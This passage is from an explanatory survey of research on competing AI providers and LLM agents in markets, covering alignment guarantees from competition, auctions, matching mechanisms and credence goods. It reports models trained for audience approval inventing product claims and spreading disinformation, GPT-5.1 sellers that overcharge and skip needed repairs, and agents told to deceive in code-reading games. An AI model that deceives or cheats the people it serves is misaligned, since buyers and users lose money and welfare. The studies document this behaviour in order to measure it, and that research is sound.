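Company A prefers the wrong drug for this patient, and company B would prefer the wrong one for a patient with the opposite needs. But the average of the two companies' utilities equals the patient's utility.

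Collina and colleagues require the user's utility to lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. More precisely, some weighted average, plus a constant, must stay within ε of the user's utility for every action in every state. The user doesn't have to calculate this average or know the weights.

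### Why misleading advice is not an equilibrium

Now suppose either company could switch to a fully honest model, which would lead the doctor to the better drug every time. In equilibrium, neither company gains by switching, so

E_honest[u + b] ≤ E_equilibrium[u + b] and E_honest[u − b] ≤ E_equilibrium[u − b].

Adding these inequalities cancels b and leaves

E_honest[u] ≤ E_equilibrium[u].

The patient therefore does at least as well in equilibrium as with honest advice. If the average matches the patient's utility only to within ε, the patient can do up to 2ε worse than with honest advice, because the mismatch can affect both sides of the inequality. The argument also works only if the honest outcome is the same whichever company switches, which is true if an honest model can tell the doctor the best action.

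High prices can last in a repeated market because each seller fears retaliation if it cuts its prices. The threat of retaliation could not sustain misleading advice in this example, because either company can bring about the honest outcome in every round, whatever its rival does.

Opposite biases are not enough to serve users unless the providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and a judge scores 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same score as the judge for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The defence gets the same score as the judge for an acquittal and nothing for a conviction, so the two sides' scores always add up to the judge's.

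If each side ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence presents half of the guilty as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as with no advice. But these strategies are not an equilibrium. Given what the defence does, the prosecutor could raise their own average score from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge's to 2, by revealing who was guilty. The prosecutor could gain even more by also presenting nearly all the innocent as guilty, but then the defence would gain by being honest. In every equilibrium, the judge averages 2.

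### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results. All of them assume the convex-hull condition and apply to every Nash equilibrium.

| What the user does | Further assumptions | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every model and takes the best action | A perfectly aligned model could reveal the best action | Within 2ε of what full information would give |
| Reports honest expectations and chooses by the logit rule | What the user knows and what the models know are substitutes, so having one makes the other less useful | Within 2ε of the same benchmark, less further losses from estimation errors and random choice |
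| Tests every model, then uses only the best one | None | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give |

The logit result is hard to apply because its proof allows for very long conversations. With two possible actions and utilities between 0 and 1, its formulas guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability only after about 60 trillion rounds. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem does not show that they do.

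The result for users who choose one model is closer to how a company might select a provider after a trial, and it needs the fewest assumptions. A provider that switched to the user's ideal model would win the user, so the honest outcome is automatically the same for every provider.

These results assume that all users have the same utility function. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows these to differ. A similar guarantee then holds for every user if providers can tailor their models to each one, but users may learn nothing if each provider has to offer everyone the same model.

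For example, suppose one provider gains 1/3 if Ann makes an informed choice and 2/3 if Ben does nothing, while its rival has the same preferences with Ann and Ben reversed. If each provider uses one model for both users, it gets 1/3 by informing them and 2/3 if neither learns anything, so both providers stay silent. With separate models for each user, the first provider would inform Ann and its rival would inform Ben.

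### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can match a user, using moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and film ratings from MovieLens. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 of the moral scenarios under one prompt, which represented the user, and under 100 rewordings of that prompt, which represented the providers. For MovieLens, people's average rating of each film represented the user, and 100 versions of a film-rating prompt represented the providers.

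The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single model's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. Its typical error was therefore about 31% and 46% smaller, respectively. A simple average did worse than the best single model on MovieLens, so the weights matter. Results were similar when the prompts described different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian or a legal analyst.

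On OpinionQA, which contains people's answers to US opinion polls and the answer distributions of nine language models, the best combination again matched individual respondents more closely than the best single model. The follow-up study found that adding models improved the match for demographic groups, but that some groups remained harder to match. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

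These tests support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts. They don't show that ε is small enough for the theorems to be useful, because they measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The prompts also ask for sincere moral judgements or film ratings, so they don't represent companies with something to sell.

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games in which up to six providers each send a single message. The user's lowest equilibrium utility was always at least the best possible utility minus 2ε, and sometimes exactly at that limit. Adding a second provider usually helped the user substantially. The providers were tables of payoffs, so the simulations check the theory's arithmetic and show how tight the limit is, but they do not test how language models compete.

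### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete, and most of the changes they measured were for the worse. The models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people choosing between them.

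One method trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems such as claims the source did not support. The table gives the results for the second method.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
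|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. These problems increased even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

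The gains also appeared when people judged the output, at least for sales. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The harms are less uniform than they appear in the abstract, which reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% increase raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Even the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the untrained model's rate varied between repeated checks. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much clearer.

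El and Zou also trained models on an audience described by demographic profiles instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval therefore made some kinds of deception more common, but which kinds depended on the audience.

### When users judge by appearance

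Both results can hold because users have different abilities in each study. In Collina and colleagues' theory, the user knows how each model behaves and can work out how good its advice is on average. El and Zou's audience saw only the two messages, so a model could win a sale by inventing a feature that nobody checked against the product.

The sellers' aims also differ from those of Collina and colleagues' providers, who care about what the user does and give the user's welfare some weight. If two sellers each care only about making the sale, one gains exactly when the other loses. An equal average of their utilities is then constant, and no other weighting depends on which product is better, so the convex-hull condition fails.

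In theory, competition can serve users even if providers care about them only a little, but small biases then matter more. If providers give the user's utility a weight of 0.01, recovering that utility from their average means multiplying the average by 100, along with any bias that does not cancel.

Sellers who care only about sales may still serve users who can judge what they are buying. Suppose two equally good sellers each win half the customers. Inventing a feature raises a seller's chance of a sale to 60% if the customer believes it and lowers it to 20% if the customer finds out. If customers find out a fraction m of the time, lying pays when

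0.6(1 − m) + 0.2m > 0.5,

or when m is below one quarter. Above that, the same competition rewards honesty. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise made-up claims. Their human test asked which pitch made people more likely to buy, and did not ask buyers whether they were satisfied afterwards.

Trying each model before choosing one doesn't solve the problem if the user can't tell good advice from bad during the trial. In the shopping experiment described earlier, participants rated the misleading adviser slightly higher than the better one until they learned whether their purchases were suitable. Users who chose by those initial ratings would have given their business to the provider of the misleading adviser.

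### Shared biases and too few providers

The medical example works because one company's gain is the other's loss, but sometimes the best treatment is no drug. Suppose each company gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and nothing otherwise. The equal average of their utilities is u + 0.1 for either drug and u for no drug, which favours prescribing a drug. With the best constant, ε is 0.05, so the patient could lose up to 0.1. Adding more drug companies with the same interest would not remove this bias. Adding a model sponsored by an insurer that gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes nothing would remove it, because the three biases would then average to the same constant for every action.

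Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar preference training as possible causes.

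These figures do not directly measure the bias that matters for the theorem. If every model is wrong because the same fact was missing from its training data, a perfectly aligned model with that data would be wrong too, and competition could not have helped. Errors that come from training every model to please its raters are more worrying, because they reflect a shared aim. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline. Some questions are hard enough that many models would get them wrong even if they had nothing in common.

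The number of providers matters most when their biases are accidental. Collina and colleagues consider developers who all aim at the user's utility but miss it independently, and calculate how many models are needed for a simple average to be reliable. With ten actions, ten states and an ε of 0.1, their formula gives about 415 models for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and well-chosen weights could reduce it, but there are far fewer leading providers. Two companies with exactly opposite interests would be enough, and the follow-up paper shows that adding providers with other biases would not remove the guarantee.

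Many products built on the same model add little variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

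## Whether markets of language models reach the predicted equilibrium

Agents in a market can share errors, but they also react to one another's errors, and these reactions can shrink or enlarge them. In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) attribute the difference to how each agent's best action depends on what the others do. When each agent does best by moving in the same direction as the others (strategic complementarity), a little irrationality can move the whole market far from the rational prediction. When each does best by moving in the opposite direction (strategic substitutability), a minority of rational agents may be enough to produce the rational outcome.

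Suppose the equilibrium price is $10, but a fifth of sellers mistakenly charge $15. If the other sellers stayed at $10, the average price would be $11. If their best response is to raise their price by 90 cents for every dollar by which the average exceeds $10, the average settles at about $13.57, whereas if their best response is to lower it at the same rate, the average settles at about $10.58.

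As with shopping agents, it also matters whether the mistakes are independent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that irrational individual choices can add up to behaviour that looks rational, but never when the mistakes are correlated.

### Double auctions

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and they trade when one side accepts the other's price. Most stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading like this in a laboratory approach the competitive equilibrium within a few rounds, although each knows only their own value or cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with language models.

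Eleven buyers had maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had minimum prices over the same range. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers to sell, so profit-maximising traders should exchange six units at about that price. Their combined gain would be $7.50, and efficiency is the share of that gain that the actual traders achieve.

Each agent could trade one unit in each of five rounds. Up to 300 times a round, the software picked an agent at random and let it post a price, which had to improve on the best offer from its own side. The researchers told the models to maximise profit but did not tell them the equilibrium price. The table shows averages over ten runs per model. Dispersion is the typical distance of trading prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

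| Traders | Round | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.6 | $2.00 | 20.1% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 5.5 | $2.33 | 27.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.4 | $1.94 | 24.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 0.72 |
| People (Smith) | 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% | Not given |
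| People (Smith) | 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |

No model's market converged fully. The smallest model's market came closest, but its final dispersion was about three times that of human markets. Struski and colleagues conclude that the models' markets were less efficient than human ones, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so the comparison is based on prices and numbers of trades.

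GPT-5.4's traders missed almost half of the possible gains on average, largely because they haggled. They usually improved an offer by one cent and waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap that way takes about 100 turns. If the gap reopened after each trade, 300 turns would allow about three trades, and GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8. Gemini's agents accepted gaps of about $0.50, but their prices never settled.

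Supply and demand were mirror images, so buyers and sellers had no economic reason to behave differently. With GPT-5.4 mini, over 90% of improvements to asking prices were one cent, while nearly 40% of improvements to bids were more than 25 cents. Buyers who concede faster push prices up, and this model's average price was above $2.00 in every round. Struski and colleagues point out that models may therefore miss the equilibrium without colluding, so a price above equilibrium is weak evidence of collusion.

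### Matching markets

Some markets, such as school admissions, have no prices. Participants submit rankings, and a fixed procedure called a mechanism matches them. A mechanism is strategy-proof for applicants if none of them can get a better place by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Applicants who maximise should then submit their true rankings without having to predict what others will do.

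Suppose Ann prefers school A, then B, then C, and each school has one place. Ben ranks A first and has priority there. Cal ranks B first, but Ann has priority over him at B. Under the Boston mechanism, schools make final decisions on first choices before they consider second choices. Ann loses A to Ben, finds B full and ends up at C, although she could have had B by falsely ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, B accepts Cal only provisionally and rejects him when Ann applies, so she gets B by ranking the schools truthfully.

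Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation easier. The table compares the models' truth-telling with results from earlier experiments with people. The models and the people received closely matched instructions only for the two deferred-acceptance mechanisms.

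| Mechanism | How it works | Strategy-proof | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold the best applicant so far | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants swap priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Also cancels priorities that block others without helping their holder | No | 87% | About 70% |
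| Boston | First choices are final | No | Much lower | Misreporting common |

The models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted version, as strategy-proofness predicts. People showed the opposite pattern. Some of the models' misreports still left a stable match, in which no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their current partners. If five applicants each told the truth 95% of the time, independently, all five would do so in only 77% of trials, yet deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When models negotiated in randomly assigned pairs instead, the match was stable in at most 60% of trials.

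Under the Boston mechanism, the models that lied usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one a truthful ranking would have got them. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, lying often got them a worse place, even in markets where the right lie would have helped. Under top trading cycles, no lie can help, so Gemini's false rankings were mistakes by the standard of self-interest.

The models may have been truthful partly because they recalled the mechanisms and the best strategies for them. Their reasoning sometimes named both, although the prompts mentioned neither, so models might be less truthful under a newly invented mechanism. Models were also less truthful when Hoshino and colleagues presented the same problem as a job market instead of school or nursery admissions.

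### Credence goods

A mechanic knows better than a driver what repair a car needs, and the driver may never find out whether the advice was honest. Economists call such services credence goods. The seller's hidden choice resembles hidden effort, except that sellers in these markets compete for the customer.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a large or a small problem with equal probability. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer whose problem is fixed gains 10, before paying for the repair, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Each seller posts a whole-number price for each repair.

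Without rules, a self-interested seller does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. At price p, a buyer who expects this gains 0.5 × 10 − p on average and should enter only if p is at most 3.4. Competition then drives the price to 3, and every large problem goes unfixed.

If buyers can verify which repair they received, sellers prefer to provide the repair with the larger margin. Buyers should therefore choose a seller who earns the same margin on both repairs, by charging 3 and 7, assuming that an indifferent seller is honest. If sellers are liable for fixing the problem, they charge 5 for either repair. Each rule doubles the market's total income, from 12 to 24 a round.

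Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness towards the buyer, or to maximise the pair's total payoff. In single-round markets without rules, the higher price averaged between 6 and 8. Buyers stayed away from every type of seller except those maximising total payoff, whose low prices attracted nearly everyone. Under liability, all the buyers entered the market, as predicted.

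With verification, buyers did the opposite of what was predicted. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them equal margins on both repairs, and nobody bought. Sellers without an objective charged 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to do only cheap repairs, and everybody bought. The prediction assumed that sellers with equal margins would be honest, but these sellers intended to cheat, so buyers were right to stay away from them.

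Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered, but cheating persisted. The table covers markets without rules in which buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Sellers | Buyers who entered | Price paid | Large problems left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | 4.66 | 99.8% |
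| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 3.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 4.37 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 3.43 | 6.4% |

At a price of 4.66, a buyer who is certain to be cheated gains only 0.34 on average and should stay out. The buyers responded to low prices and ignored what the margins implied about the seller's incentives. Letting them recognise sellers reduced the share of large problems left unfixed to 86.7% for sellers without an objective, but had no effect on self-interested sellers. Theory predicts no effect on self-interested sellers because everyone knows when the last round will be, as in the Vending-Bench Arena.

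The reported effects on welfare are less reliable. If the price is 3.95 and no large problem is fixed, a buyer should gain about 1.05 from entering. Yet buyers facing self-interested sellers averaged 2.50, more than they should get from either entering or staying out. Small problems may have been unusually common in those runs. The sellers who maximised total payoff lost money on average, so a real firm could not keep that objective for long.

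### Forecasting how many others will join

A messaging app is worth more when more people use it, so decisions to join are strategic complements. Each agent has to forecast how many others will join. In a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium, everyone makes the same forecast and that forecast is correct.

Suppose six researchers value a conference at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, plus 0.5 for each other person who attends, and attending costs 4.4. If the top four attend, the one who values it at 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. The one who values it at 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them. A forecast that four will attend is therefore self-fulfilling.

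In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents, whose own values ran from 0 to 49, play a version of this game. They asked the agents for forecasts at six prices, at which 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 agents should join. Each participant added 0.25 to the others' payoffs in one condition and 0.75 in another.

When the agents had no history, their forecasts were too low at low prices and too high at high prices. The root-mean-square error was 6.7 agents when network effects were weak and 14.0 when they were strong. Always answering 25 would have given an error of 17.1, so with strong effects the agents did only slightly better than a constant guess.

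Strong network effects also make the forecast harder. When the price rises by 1, participation falls by 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.3 in the weak condition and by 4 in the strong one, because each departure makes joining less attractive to the rest. An agent that underestimated this chain of departures would make the errors that Liu and colleagues observed.

They then let agents see earlier rounds while the price rose, fell, or swung up and down, with swings that either narrowed towards a middle price or widened away from it. The table shows the typical error with the shortest history (one round) and the longest.

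| Price path | Weak effects, shortest | Weak effects, longest | Strong effects, shortest | Strong effects, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Narrowing swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Widening swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Past rounds are irrelevant in the predicted equilibrium because the current price determines who joins. A long history still helped the models get closer to it, especially when prices moved steadily. Showing them only one past round could be worse than showing them none, perhaps because agents stayed too close to the last turnout after the price had jumped.

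These errors measure distance from the equilibrium, which can differ from the number of agents that actually join. With strong effects and a price of 37.49, all 50 agents should join in equilibrium. But if everyone forecast 40, only 42 would join. An agent that forecast 42 would then have an error of eight, even though it predicted the number correctly.

### Reasoning, preferences and beliefs

The agents may have reasoned too little, pursued something other than the assigned payoff, or held wrong beliefs about the others. Erlei and Meub could test the role of preferences because they varied the sellers' objectives. Cheating went from almost universal to rare as the objective changed, so an inability to act honestly does not explain why the self-interested sellers cheated. Sellers given no objective cheated almost as much as the self-interested ones, which an economist would not have predicted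 from the even splits that many models offered in dictator games.

Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, so ranking truthfully is best whatever an agent believes about the others. Gemini's false rankings must therefore come from misunderstanding the rules or from some other aim. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether models that misreported their preferences to their own disadvantage had misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, so turning it on would be a simple test for that model.

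Liu and colleagues recorded the agents' forecasts directly, which shows that the errors arose before any agent decided whether to join. But an agent may have failed to find the equilibrium, or it may have found it and expected the others to fail. To distinguish these explanations, one could place a single model among 49 simple programs that play the equilibrium and tell the model that they do.

The auction doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. A trader that holds out for another cent may put too much weight on its margin, ignore the risk of not trading, or predict that the other side will concede. The general instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so traders may also have misjudged how much time remained, which could be tested by adding a countdown.

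Developers have since released stronger models, and better reasoning may remove some of these errors. It would not stop self-interested sellers from cheating in a market without rules, because the theory predicts cheating there.

### When agents can read each other's code

The equilibrium predictions above assume that no agent can inspect another's decision procedure before acting. Software agents could sometimes do so, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether such abilities call for new equilibrium concepts. One candidate is program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as being in equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program.

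In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a single ordinary round, both defect. If each player instead submits a program that cooperates when the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, both get 3. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though there are no future rounds in which to punish defection. Two sellers could keep prices high in the same way.

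A single extra space in one program would break this arrangement. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more robust program that cooperates if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs provably cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate.

Program equilibrium may permit too many outcomes to be useful for prediction. Programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. An economist would still need to know which programs the agents will write.

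Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could read strategic code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled almost every meaningful name in the code.

They then had Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches, showing it the opponent's previous program each time. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game,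 the plain payoff maximisers took over.

This calculation compares only three types of agent, so some other program might do better. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and converged on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and does not need to read any code.
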